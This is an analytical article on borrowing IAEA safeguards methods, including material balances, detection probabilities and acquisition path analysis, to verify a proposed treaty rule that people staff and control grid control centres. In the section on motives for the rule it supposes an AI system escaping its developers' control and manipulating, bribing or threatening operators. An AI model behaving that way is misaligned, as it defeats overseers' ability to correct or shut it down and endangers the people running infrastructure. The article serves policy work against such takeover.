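# Using IAEA safeguards techniques to verify that human operators staff and control critical facilities

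## What IAEA safeguards do and what a human-staffing rule would ask of them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the civilian use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's reports. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gave the IAEA the job of verifying treaty members' promises about nuclear material, and most of the agency's inspection work now falls under that treaty.

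Under a staffing rule, states would promise that authorised people fill named posts at critical facilities, such as the control centres that run power grids, and that certain commands come from those people and not from a machine. States would report the facilities to an international inspectorate and open them to its checks. Neither the rule nor the inspectorate exists. The inspectorate would have to confirm, from outside, that a government keeps its promises about what happens inside its own facilities. The IAEA has worked on that problem for more than sixty years, and some of its methods may transfer.

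### Who makes the agreements and what a state declares

The idea of safeguards is older than the IAEA. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada called for inspections to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the members of the new United Nations could not agree on an organisation to carry out inspections, so exporting countries began on their own. A state that sold a research reactor made the buyer declare a peaceful purpose, and some sellers also sent inspectors. The IAEA gradually took over this work. Its first procedures, in 1959, covered a single Japanese research reactor running on Canadian uranium.

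The 1945 declaration also warned that no system of safeguards can "of itself provide an effective guarantee" against a nation bent on aggression, and the same would be true of a staffing inspectorate. Inspections are meant to deter a government from misusing its uranium by making it more likely that other governments find out in time, but inspectors do not physically prevent misuse.

The IAEA can inspect only under a safeguards agreement, which it concludes with a state or group of states, sometimes together with a regional body such as Euratom, the European nuclear community. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) distinguishes agreements by what they cover. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory or under its control. An item-specific agreement covers only the material, equipment or facilities it lists. The five nuclear-weapon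 states recognised by the NPT choose which civilian facilities to offer for safeguards.

Inspectors enforcing a staffing rule would need to check that declarations are complete as well as correct, even though the rule looks item-specific because it would apply to a list of declared facilities. A roster could be accurate while a second, unreported control room ran the grid. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that some states with comprehensive agreements had nuclear material and activities at places they had never reported, while inspectors had been concentrating on the reported ones. Since then the agency has checked every declaration under these agreements for both correctness and completeness. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's Board of Governors approved as a model text in 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can check completeness.

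The information a state provides depends on its safeguards agreement, but the core is an inventory. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the physical inventory listing, in which a facility records the type, quantity, exact location and form (pellets, powder, gas, solution) of all the nuclear material it holds, along with any changes since the last report. The state also supplies design information describing the facility's layout, equipment and procedures, which inspectors then check on site. A facility attachment sets the safeguards procedures for that specific facility.

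States once had to send the IAEA preliminary design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility. Since 1992 the agency has asked for it as soon as the state decides to build or to authorise building, which gives the agency much more time to plan inspections.

Most of this has a plausible counterpart for staffing. The state would declare each facility, the posts that people must fill there, the people authorised to fill them and the commands that only those people may give. It would describe the control system, including every route by which a command can reach the equipment. It would also report any plan to automate as soon as it decides on one, so that inspectors have time to work out what the new control software can do before it goes live.

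### How the IAEA compares its sources

The IAEA tests a state's declarations against other evidence. Krawec sorts the agency's information into three streams: what the state provides, what inspectors collect in the field, and any other relevant information, including open sources, the agency's databases and what states volunteer about each other. Analysts compare the streams about once a year. Krawec considers this cross-checking the feature that makes the system work, and the reasoning is sound, because a government that falsifies its books must also make the physical stock, the instruments and the trade records match them.

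For the third stream, the agency's Open Source Information System automatically gathers news reports, scientific articles, commercial announcements and social media posts on nuclear subjects, and updates its collection twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and ranks items by likely relevance. An analyst responsible for the country then confirms or discards each item.

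At a research reactor, for example, Carlson and colleagues explain that if inspectors can confirm the declared fuel is still there, they can conclude that nobody has diverted it. But the operator could still misuse the reactor by putting undeclared uranium into or around the core, where it turns into plutonium. No declared fuel would be missing. For states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA therefore has three objectives: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

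The agency seeks what the glossary calls "credible assurances" about them, not certainty, and publishes its conclusions once a year. If it finds that a state has broken its agreement, the director general takes the matter to the Board of Governors, which must report non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council.

### Five techniques

Material accountancy is the oldest part of the inspector's work. The state measures and records its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what is physically present. Any difference too large to be measurement error needs an explanation.

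Inspectors cannot measure everything at every visit, so they rely on continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that what they verified earlier has not changed. For example, inspectors who measured a container in March do not have to measure it again in September if the evidence since then is intact. If there is a gap in the evidence, they can no longer rely on the March result to establish what is in the container.

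Much of that evidence comes from containment and surveillance, which relies on seals, physical barriers and cameras. These show whether anyone has opened or moved something since the last inspection, but they don't measure the material itself.

Unattended monitoring adds instruments that record while no inspector is on site. If the instruments also send their data to the inspectorate, it is called remote monitoring. Not all states permit this, and the IAEA accounts for that when planning its work in a country.

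Complementary access is a short-notice visit under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors use it to check that a state's declarations are correct and complete, and it can take them to places where they do no routine counting.

All five techniques were developed for nuclear material, which can be weighed and stays where people put it. An operator leaves after eight hours and another takes over, so accountancy and seals will need more adapting than short-notice visits will.

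### Why anyone would want a staffing rule

The case for the rule starts from AI systems' dependence on people. Computers need electricity, cooling, network connections and spare parts, and people still do much of the work of supplying them. If an AI system escaped human control, so that its developers could no longer correct it or switch it off, it would still depend on people as long as essential infrastructure could not run without them. They could cut the supply to a data centre, refuse an instruction or stop coming to work. People would lose this leverage once software could run all of this infrastructure by itself, and that may happen gradually, as control rooms are automated one by one, without anyone having decided to give it up.

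A human-staffing rule needs a treaty because a government has little reason to forbid automation at home if it suspects that its rivals are automating. A grid company that hands its control room to software saves wages and may get faster decisions, and a government that forbids the change gives up those benefits. The ban would not fully protect its own country either, since an escaped system could run on computers in whichever country had kept the fewest human operators. Verification would address the suspicion by letting each government see that the others were also keeping people in control.

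The first difficulty with this argument is that people can be deceived, bribed or threatened. An AI system capable enough to escape its developers might find it easier to manipulate five operators than to do without them, and an inspectorate's count of five people in the room would still be correct. Keeping people at the controls means that someone could refuse and that there would be some witnesses, but it does not ensure that anyone refuses.

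A rule confined to grid control centres would also miss data centres with their own generators, which depend far less on the public grid. Extending the rule to power stations, fuel supply and chip factories would close more of this gap but multiply the inspectorate's work.

Facilities also need some automation. Protective relays on a power line open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault, far faster than a person could react, and without them faults would wreck equipment and spread. A staffing rule therefore cannot demand that a person cause every action in a facility. It has to list the commands reserved for people and leave the rest to machines, so drafting that list is about as important as setting the number of posts.

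These problems limit what a human-staffing rule can achieve, but the rule still makes sense as one barrier among several. It is valuable mostly because dismantling it takes time and would be hard to hide while inspectors are present.

### What governments and researchers have said so far

Governments have begun to talk about human control over AI, mainly in weapons. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said in one sentence that humans would take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in another that no "major military operation" would be launched without human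 involvement. The second version is narrower and might not cover a single drone strike, whereas the first would cover even the choice of a patrol route.

China's published account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would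 work.

So there is political interest in the general idea at the highest level, but nothing yet that an inspector could check. "Involved" could mean that an officer gives the order, approves a machine's recommendation or merely watches a screen. Safeguards agreements became verifiable by specifying the material they covered, the reports a state had to submit and the access inspectors would have. A promise of human control would need to be equally specific, and military command posts are among the last places where a state would accept such terms. Civilian infrastructure is probably an easier place to begin, though grid control centres also hold sensitive information.

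Research has come closer to covering the techniques than to covering human staffing. Krawec takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each in two areas, AI model development and the computing hardware that models run on, but not in staffing. Krawec assesses how feasible each tool would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be used, but takes no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

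Three of the tools get a full discussion, and their ratings differ for reasons that also apply to staffing. A public database of open-source information on AI rates high because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. Voluntary reporting by AI developers, beyond what the law requires, rates medium because some developers already publish a good deal about their models, but the reporting lasts only as long as they are willing to continue it. A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the IAEA's physical inventory listing, rates low for now because it requires a central body with the power to demand it.

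A declared roster of operators is closest to that last tool and would need the same kind of body to support it. It would also need the same confidentiality, perhaps more, because a list of the people who can black out a city would help anyone planning to coerce them. The open-source work could start sooner because collecting job advertisements, union notices and tenders for control software requires no treaty. These sources already provide some evidence of which control rooms are losing their staff.

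### An invented control centre

The following example uses an invented facility and invented numbers to show what the techniques can and cannot do.

A state has declared a grid control centre, where operators monitor flows and voltages across a region's high-voltage network and send commands to distant substations. The centre runs three eight-hour shifts a day. The staffing rule requires five posts on every shift, each filled by a person on the authorised list. A 365-day year has 1,095 shifts, so the state must account to the inspectorate for 5,475 filled posts.

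The declaration also lists the switching commands that only a person may issue. A switching command opens or closes a breaker to connect or disconnect part of the network. The list might include cutting off a large customer such as a data centre, disconnecting a district to prevent a wider collapse, and restoring supply after a blackout. Protective relays are not on the list and still operate automatically.

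The IAEA's three objectives can be applied to this centre, though imperfectly. Diversion corresponds to a post that is empty or filled by someone who is not on the authorised list. Undeclared production at a declared site corresponds to a machine issuing commands reserved for people. This is closely similar to the research reactor case, because the right people can fill all 5,475 posts and still only watch while software does the switching. An undeclared facility corresponds to a second control room, or a remote connection, from which someone or something can operate the same breakers.

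Counting people addresses only the first of these, which is also the easiest to state in numbers. The figure of 5,475 is a total for the year, not the number of people an inspector could find in the building on any one day. At any moment the centre should have five authorised people at their posts, and an inspector who finds them there has verified one of the year's 1,095 shifts.

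## Deciding what counts as a violation and how fast it must be found

An inspectorate must decide how large a violation it needs to be able to find, how soon, and with what probability. Until it does, an inspector who finds five authorised people at their posts can conclude very little. The IAEA faced the same questions about nuclear material in the 1970s and still uses several of the figures it adopted then.

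### Turning a promise into numbers

An inspector cannot measure a promise not to build nuclear weapons, so Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, separate the purpose of a comprehensive agreement, which is to verify that promise, from the technical objective of the inspections. Paragraph 28 of the model agreement defines that objective as the "timely detection" of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. To plan inspections, the IAEA narrowed this to being able to detect, in time, that one significant quantity has left a facility.

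Paragraph 28 contains no numbers. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group of technical experts spent several years working on figures for planning and evaluating inspections. The group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

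Conversion time is the estimated time a state would need to turn a given form of material into weapon components. The estimates assume a worst case in which the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. They exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly. The table lists the IAEA's conversion times alongside its goals for detecting an abrupt diversion, which appear in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

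| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh compounds such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated (used) reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

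Suppose a state starts converting material the day after an inspection, and the next inspection is certain to reveal it. The warning time from inspections is then the conversion time minus the interval between visits. If irradiated fuel takes three months to convert, monthly visits give about two months' warning. Plutonium metal takes seven to ten days, so weapon components could be ready about three weeks before the next monthly visit.

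Cochran thought a conversion time of seven to ten days was realistic, based on a calculation that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Cochran found the one-month detection goal puzzling because it is longer than the conversion time, when it should be shorter. Cochran added that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state, and barely long enough for the IAEA's staff to write their report to the Board of Governors.

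The remaining number is the detection probability, the chance that verification reveals a violation of a stated size if one has occurred. The IAEA's inspection criteria set it at 20, 50 or 90 per cent, with higher levels for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It is the chance that inspectors examine the right item multiplied by the chance that they recognise what is wrong with it. If they have a 50 per cent chance of picking a falsified container and an 80 per cent chance of noticing the falsification, the detection probability is 40 per cent.

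Even a low probability of detection can deter violations. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) points out that a 10 per cent chance of detection keeps a state from being more than 90 per cent confident of escaping notice. The deterrent effect also depends on the penalty. A government caught diverting plutonium risks sanctions or war, while one caught leaving a control room unstaffed would probably face only minor consequences. To deter equally well, a staffing inspectorate would therefore need either higher detection probabilities than the IAEA or heavier penalties for staffing violations.

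### The dispute over eight kilograms

Critics have attacked the significant quantities for decades, mainly because a bomb can be made with less material. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, asked the IAEA to cut its values about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. They noted that the Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and that weapon designers had since learned to use less. They also argued that the threshold should be well below the amount needed for one weapon, because a state can take material from several places.

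In their example of a plutonium fuel plant, about 15 kilograms of plutonium collects inside the equipment each year, and operators can measure it only to within about 10 per cent. After five years the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kilograms, roughly one significant quantity, and the IAEA becomes seriously concerned. If the threshold were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the agency would have to ask the plant to shut down and clean out its equipment.

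Cochran and Paine reprint the reply of Bruno Pellaud, then head of IAEA safeguards. Pellaud wrote that repeated reviews had considered the mass and composition of the material, access to weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found insufficient reason to change the values. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, including amounts below 8 kilograms.

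In a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report, IAEA spokesman David Kyd agreed that countries with advanced weapons knowledge could use less material, but said "We are in the hands of our member states," which set the benchmarks. Accounting for smaller losses could easily double the agency's annual inspection spending, then $68 million.

Cost is still an obstacle to lowering the threshold. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms for plutonium, and estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which makes any change a political fight among its members.

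The critics have the better technical case. Pellaud's point is true but does not refute theirs, because inspectors who plan to detect 8 kilograms will put in less effort than they would need to find 4. However, a stricter threshold would not help if the members will not pay to verify it. The negotiators of a staffing rule should expect the same bargaining and include in the treaty a date for reviewing their numbers, because governments that have budgeted for a lenient threshold will be reluctant to tighten it.

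### Following the paths a violator could take

The IAEA's older inspection criteria listed what inspectors had to do at each type of facility but not what each activity was meant to detect. According to the IAEA, inspectors came to focus on completing the list. The agency now starts with an acquisition path analysis, which lists every technically plausible sequence of steps a state could take to obtain weapon material. The agency then treats each step as something to detect.

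For example, a state with a declared uranium processing plant and a declared research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium at another secret site. The IAEA would set a technical objective for each of these four steps. The state has to complete all four undetected, which favours the inspectors. If they had an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting each step, they would have a 59 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

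The analysis covers what a state could do, not what it intends. The same approach would suit a staffing inspectorate, because a post is unstaffed whether a power company cannot recruit for the night shift or a government is testing whether it can do without operators.

To run the network without human consent at the invented grid control centre, someone must obtain software that can decide on switching, connect it to the breakers, stop the operators from overriding it, and make the declarations and records look normal. An inspectorate that only counts people might detect the third of these steps, but only if the operators had left the room.

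Violations of the rule at a declared facility fall into four broad kinds:

- **An empty post.** This is the easiest violation to recognise, provided that someone is there to look.
- **An unauthorised stand-in.** The post is filled, but by someone who is not on the authorised list. The IAEA's equivalent is a dummy fuel assembly in place of a real one. Inspectors must check identity as well as numbers.
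- **One person counted at two sites.** States can borrow nuclear material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. To catch the staffing version, inspectors would have to compare rosters for the same hours across sites, or visit both at once.
- **People present while a machine decides.** Software may issue the reserved commands itself, or operators may approve its proposals without considering them.

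Whether a staffing shortfall is significant depends on how it is spread over time as well as on its total size. The IAEA distinguishes protracted diversion, in which a state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity, from abrupt diversion, in which it takes the whole amount at once. If the centre leaves one of its five posts empty on every shift for a year, it misses 1,095 of its 5,475 required post-shifts, or 20 per cent, but four people are always there to refuse a command. If it leaves all five posts empty for a single eight-hour shift, it misses less than 0.1 per cent of the year's total, but nobody is there to refuse a command during that shift.

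Under a single threshold in posts per year, the less dangerous case would therefore count as far worse. The inspectorate would need one limit for gradual understaffing and another for any period, however short, in which no authorised person controls the reserved commands.

It would also have to tolerate some innocent gaps, such as when an operator falls ill or a replacement gets stuck in traffic. The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm at about 1 per cent. That is manageable for an account that, as Heinonen (2017) notes, usually covers a year. If the inspectorate tested each of the centre's 1,095 shifts separately at the same rate, it would have to investigate about 11 false alarms a year at this facility alone. A short grace period for an empty post would prevent many of them, but it would also give a violator that much more time before an alarm.

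### How quickly three control centres could do without people

For a staffing rule, the counterpart of conversion time is switchover time, which is how long someone would need to get a facility running without its operators. It depends mostly on the equipment already in place, as three invented control centres show. Their switchover times are illustrative.

In a centre that cannot operate automatically, the control system carries commands to the substations but has no software that could choose them. A cautious company might need years to automate such a centre, because mistakes on a live network cause blackouts. The inspectorate would estimate a shorter time by assuming the worst, as the IAEA does. It would suppose that the state had already written the software and tested it on a simulator elsewhere, and only had to install and connect it. If that took three months, monthly inspections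 would give about two months' warning, as with irradiated fuel.

They would do so only if the inspectors examined the equipment, because the operators could keep filling every post until the day the software took over, and the attendance records would be perfect throughout the three months. The estimate would also need frequent review, because a state can copy control software from another country in minutes, whereas it has to build a plant to process plutonium.

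In the next centre the automation is installed but disabled. Perhaps the company bought a control package with an automatic mode and turned that mode off to comply with the rule. Someone with the right password could turn it on in seconds, which is shorter than any interval between inspections, so inspections would give no advance warning. Even an inspector stationed permanently in the control room would learn of the change only as it happened.

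Enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium, pose a similar problem for the IAEA. Cochran quotes the nuclear analyst Marvin Miller on "breakout", in which a state openly takes over a safeguarded plant that makes reactor fuel and reconfigures it to produce weapon-grade uranium. After reconfiguration, a centrifuge plant typically reaches full production within hours, while a plant using the older gaseous diffusion process needs months. Both can make the same permitted product, so inspectors who looked only at the product would miss the difference in warning time.

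Treaty drafters could use this by making the switchover slower. They could require the company to remove the hardware that links the software to the breakers and store it elsewhere, so that reconnecting it would take weeks. Sealing the disabled equipment is a weaker option, because a seal only shows that someone has interfered. The inspectorate would also need an inventory of the relevant software and connections. A good model would be the essential equipment list that the IAEA already draws up for each nuclear facility, which covers the items that affect what the facility can do.

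In the last centre the automation is running and people supervise it. Whether this breaks the rule depends on which commands the software issues. If it only balances routine flows and people still give every command on the reserved list, the centre complies, though a single change of settings might let the software give the reserved commands too. If the software already gives those commands while five people watch, the violation is under way and it is too late for early warning. Inspectors would have to establish who or what issued each command, which they can't do by counting staff.

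Verification must therefore cover equipment as well as attendance at all three centres. Attendance checks can show whether people are at their posts today, but the time the state would need to replace them depends on the software, its connections and its permissions.

### What an unstaffed hour leaves behind

The analogy with nuclear material is weakest in what remains after a violation. The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so if a state diverts 8 kilograms and inspectors discover the loss two years later, the material is still a threat, though governments may be able to find and recover it. When operators return to their desks after an unstaffed hour, they control the grid again, and no stockpile remains. A hundred such hours spread over a year do not combine into something more dangerous the way small thefts of plutonium do.

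Discovering a violation late is therefore less useful for a staffing rule. It may deter the next violation, but there is nothing to recover. Violations are also less likely to be discovered at all. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, all IAEA verification assumes that a state that breaks its agreement will produce physical signs or inconsistencies in its information that inspectors should be able to detect. The IAEA also recognises that the chance of detecting an event depends on how long the evidence lasts. The evidence of an empty control room may last only as long as the absence, unless an instrument records it. Twelve surprise visits a year, each covering one shift, would give inspectors about a 1 per cent chance of witnessing a particular empty shift.

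These differences should change the inspectorate's priorities. Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, observes that in practice the agency gives more weight to its quantity goal, which covers how much material could have gone missing over the accounting period, than to its timeliness goal. This makes sense for nuclear material because it accumulates. For staffing, the total hours missed matter less than whether people are there when a decision has to be made.

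The effects of absences can accumulate, however. A night without operators may be a trial run from which the company learns that its software can cope and gets data to improve it. Operators who rarely act lose practice, and the company may decide not to replace those who retire. A series of brief, apparently harmless absences could therefore shorten the switchover time, so inspectors who find an absence should ask what was controlling the network during it.

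The rule is meant for an emergency in which people need to refuse a machine's command or cut off its power. A government could staff every post for ten years and then remove the operators when that emergency came. Working software already connected to the breakers could keep the grid running without them, but if the company had removed that connection, nothing would be ready to replace them.

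## Accounting for operators as the IAEA accounts for material

Material accountancy compares a nuclear plant's records with the material physically present, usually once a year. A staffing inspectorate could keep similar accounts of the people who run a control room. Counting people would be easier than measuring nuclear material, because it involves no measurement error.

### The material balance

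The company operating the plant first divides it into material balance areas. An area qualifies if the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary and, when necessary, the stock inside it. For each area, the IAEA defines material unaccounted for (MUF) over the period between two physical inventories:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period.
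- X is the sum of all increases, such as deliveries.
- Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments, measured waste and radioactive decay.
- PE is the physical inventory at the end of the period.

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 390, so its book inventory is 130 kilograms. If the operator measures 127 kilograms at the end of the year, MUF is 3 kilograms. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain.

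Whether 3 kilograms matters depends on how well the operator can measure. Suppose the standard error is 1 kilogram for each of the two inventories and 2 kilograms each for the year's receipts and shipments. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of MUF (σMUF) is √(1² + 1² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.2 kilograms. Analysts usually treat a MUF within two or three standard deviations of zero as consistent with no loss. Two standard deviations are about 6.3 kilograms, so the missing 3 kilograms would not raise an alarm.

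If someone had stolen 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would be about 70 per cent, because measurement error could push the recorded MUF below the 6.3-kilogram alarm threshold. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut false alarms from about 5 per cent of balances to 0.3 per cent, but it would also cut the chance of catching the theft to about 32 per cent.

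The IAEA's advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent with a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that simply making the test more sensitive is risky, because operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch off the detection system.

To meet the stricter end of that recommendation, a loss has to be at least 3.29 standard deviations. An alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations keeps false alarms of a loss to 5 per cent, and the true loss must lie another 1.645 above the alarm to trigger it 95 per cent of the time. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the resulting formula for the smallest loss that accountancy can be expected to detect:

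E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative measurement uncertainty and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. In 1990 Marvin Miller applied the formula to the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, which would extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year. With an uncertainty of 1 per cent and one inventory a year, E was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities.

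More frequent inventories help because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. By the same formula, a weekly balance would bring the detectable loss below 5 kilograms. But Kuperman and colleagues note that an inventory of a large plant takes about a week, since the operator must clean out the equipment and measure what is in it. Near-real-time accountancy avoids this by using instruments and estimates while the plant keeps running, but its figures are less certain.

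### Why bulk material never balances

Some nuclear material comes in items that an inspector can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies with serial numbers. If an area holds only items, its MUF should be exactly zero. Any other value needs investigation, although the cause may be just a clerical mistake.

Powders, liquids and gases, however, stick to the inside of pipes and end up in filters, scrap and waste, and every measurement of them has some error. The IAEA therefore expects a non-zero MUF wherever a plant handles material in bulk. Its standard figures for the uncertainty of a material balance are 0.2 per cent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent at a plant making plutonium fuel and 25 per cent at a separate waste store.

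Soon after Japan's plutonium fuel plant at Tokai opened in 1988, operators noticed plutonium collecting in the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which technicians handle it. The company and the US laboratory at Los Alamos built a system to measure these deposits from outside, but its measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. Fifteen per cent of that is roughly 10 kilograms, so even if all the missing plutonium was stuck in the equipment, the measurements could not rule out the theft of a significant quantity.

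According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA wanted the company to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the contents directly, and the company resisted until a campaign group in Washington made the discrepancy public. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials then confirmed the plutonium was dust inside 17 gloveboxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," said a company spokesman. The company spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kilograms, still more than one significant quantity.

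Kuperman and colleagues use the case to argue against building more such plants, and it particularly supports them on timeliness. Settling most of the discrepancy took more than two years after the disclosure, even though Japan was cooperating with the IAEA, which has never accused it of intending to divert plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of plutonium in this form within one month.

### Hiding a loss in the error or in the records

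A state that removes plutonium can report its closing inventory truthfully and hope that nobody notices the loss. If it takes 5 kilograms, for example, material unaccounted for (MUF) rises by 5 kilograms. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. It works best at plants with poor measurements or a very large throughput, where 5 kilograms is well within the expected error.

The state can also take plutonium from several containers and falsify its records to list them as full. The books then balance and MUF looks normal. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring one of those containers and comparing the result with the declared figure. The IAEA calls this diversion into D, where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors'.

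A staffing violator would have far less room for the honest method, because a missing operator can't be explained as a rounding error. A company that leaves a post empty must either report the gap or lie about it, and inspectors can check a lie about a named person at a stated time. This is the main advantage of item accounting for a staffing rule, and treaty drafters could easily lose it by setting too wide a tolerance.

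Suppose the grace period for late arrivals is 15 minutes per post on every shift. The invented grid control centre fills 5,475 posts a year, so the allowance would total 1,369 hours, or 171 eight-hour shifts at one post. A company could deliberately leave posts empty for all of that time without appearing to be in breach, much as a state with a plutonium plant could hide diversion within measurement error. Logging actual arrival times and limiting the total lateness allowed each year would remove most of the problem.

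### A register of authorised operators

The material balance can be applied almost unchanged to the people whom a state has authorised to fill the posts. The control centre begins the year with 30 of them on its register. During the year it authorises four new hires and receives two operators from another centre, so X is 6. Three people resign, one retires and one transfers out, so Y is 5. The book inventory is 31. Inspectors then check the identity of every operator and find 30:

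(30 + 6 − 5) − 30 = 1

One person is unaccounted for. The operator may be travelling, or may have left without the company reporting it. The company may also have invented the name to make an empty post look staffed. If inspectors found 32 people instead, the result would be −1, and someone would be working in the control room without appearing on the register.

Taking this inventory is difficult because only five of the 30 operators are at work at any one time and a control centre cannot stop for a count. Inspectors could check identities as people came on shift over a week or two, then see anyone they missed by appointment. They would need a reliable form of identification to avoid counting the same person twice under different names.

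The register should also automatically remove operators whose licences have expired or who have not worked a shift for a set number of months, just as nuclear facilities record the decay of stored plutonium-241 as a decrease in their books. Otherwise the register would slowly fill with people who could no longer run the network.

Inspectors can also check the register against the roster. If each operator works 220 shifts a year, the centre needs 25 operators to fill its 5,475 posts. With 30, it has a comfortable margin. If the register shrank to 20 and the company still reported full attendance, each operator would have to work about 274 shifts a year. That is possible with a lot of overtime, which payroll records should then show.

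#### Matching people between sites

When nuclear material moves, one facility reports a shipment and another reports a receipt. The IAEA pairs these reports, a task it calls transit matching, and twice a year it sends states the results and requests any follow-up information. A staffing inspectorate could match reports of operator transfers in the same way. If the northern control centre reports that an operator left for the southern one on 1 March, the southern centre should report an arrival, and only one of them should count that person afterwards.

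The inspectorate would also need to compare rosters, because matching transfers would not catch an operator who stays on one register and quietly works at both sites. An operator listed at the northern site until 6 a.m. and at the southern site, 300 kilometres away, from 6 a.m. cannot have worked both shifts in full. A computer can search a whole country's rosters for such cases in seconds.

The search depends on each person having one identifying number across all declared facilities. The IAEA requires a batch of material to have a unique identifier only within its own balance area. That rule would be too weak for people, because they can walk from one area to another. A code number would work as well as a name for the comparison and would reveal less about who runs the grid.

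Some operators may be authorised at two centres, for instance as emergency cover. The register should list them at both but count them once in the national total. Otherwise, two centres could each look fully staffed while depending on the same five people to respond to the same blackout.

#### What the boundary should be

If a state asks, the IAEA can draw a special balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors then measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves without having to see what happens inside. This arrangement would suit a control room, since inspectors could identify people at the door without reading the screens. They would need other evidence to establish whether anyone inside was sitting at the consoles.

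### Leave, waivers and other adjustments

A balanced register shows that the operators exist but not that they came to work, so the inspectorate also needs an account of posts. Suppose the control centre reports that it filled 5,431 of its 5,475 posts and had waivers for another 38 because of a flood and an influenza outbreak. The remaining six posts are unexplained.

The company could make those six disappear by writing six more waivers. Nuclear accounts have the same weakness. The IAEA calls entries such as discarded waste, decay and corrections to earlier figures "MUF tuners" because a state can use them to set MUF to any value it wants if inspectors do not verify them.

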